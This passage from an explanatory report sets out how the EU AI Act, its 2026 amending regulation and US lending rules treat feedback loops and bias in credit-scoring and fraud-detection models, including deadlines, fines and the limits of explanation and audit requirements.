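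This clearly covers a model that updates itself. It is less clear whether it covers a model that staff retrain once a year and release as a new version, even though the loop can be the same. The article also sets no limit on how far a gap may grow. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

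The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

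Whether a model counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The table draws on *Annex III*, which lists the high-risk uses, *Recital 58*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons, and *Recital 59*, all as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Purpose | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category |
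| Calculating a bank's capital requirement | Not high-risk, according to Recital 58 |
| Deciding whether to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits | High-risk |
| Choosing which benefit claims to investigate | Probably high-risk if the system evaluates entitlement; otherwise unclear |
| Administrative work by tax authorities | Not high-risk as law enforcement, according to Recital 59 |
| Choosing firms for routine inspections | Not listed |

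The fraud exception applies to the credit category, not to benefits. Recital 58 explicitly includes systems that determine whether people are legitimately entitled to the benefits they receive. Criminal investigations also differ from administrative tax work, and Annex III lists several police uses, including profiling people to detect crime.

These categories don't match the evidence on feedback. Pombal and colleagues' experiment with account fraud gave some of the clearest signs of a growing gap, yet a model used only to detect financial fraud is exempt from the duty. A product that combines fraud detection with a high-risk use may not be exempt. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a whole system as high-risk if its intended purpose includes one high-risk use (European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification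 of high-risk AI systems* (2026)).

The July regulation also makes it easier to test for bias. Its Article 4a lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, as an exception, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. For deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk, the article permits such tests but doesn't require them, and it specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

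The safeguards include strict access controls and deletion of the individual data once the organisation has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Because that data may have to be deleted, anyone who wants to follow a gap over several years should plan to keep the results for each group and round.

Banks have about a year to prepare. Isaca, an association of IT auditors, advises them to start testing now because correcting a biased model takes months, according to *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr*, an article in the German trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin (2026). Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A bank that builds or substantially changes a scoring system has the fuller duties of a provider, including risk management and data quality,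 while one that only uses a system is responsible for monitoring and human oversight.

### United States rules

The United States has no equivalent duty concerning feedback loops in lending, so general rules on discrimination and model risk have to cover them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision.

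A feedback loop can produce unequal results without anyone intending them, so lenders need to know whether the law covers disparate impact, meaning the unequal effects of neutral policies. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders should check the current version, as well as state law and the separate Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants about their race, except in certain self-tests, so many lenders have to estimate race from names and addresses, as the researchers who studied US tax audits did.

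On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in issuing new guidance to replace SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on managing model risk (OCC, 2026). The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents. The exclusion doesn't name conventional credit and fraud models, but a bank that uses a language model to assess applications would have less guidance.

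The OCC later issued a separate framework for supervising AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) had anticipated it in May. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework in November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that the framework leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group also says the OCC left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. One of the group's directors gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all.

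Better Markets wants lenders to explain every refusal made with AI and to submit their models to independent audits. An explanation can help an applicant correct a mistake, but it is unlikely to reveal a feedback loop. "Short credit history" may be an accurate reason for each refusal even when earlier refusals kept the history short. An audit could find the loop if the auditor had repayment data from a sample of applicants approved at random and results from several versions of the model.
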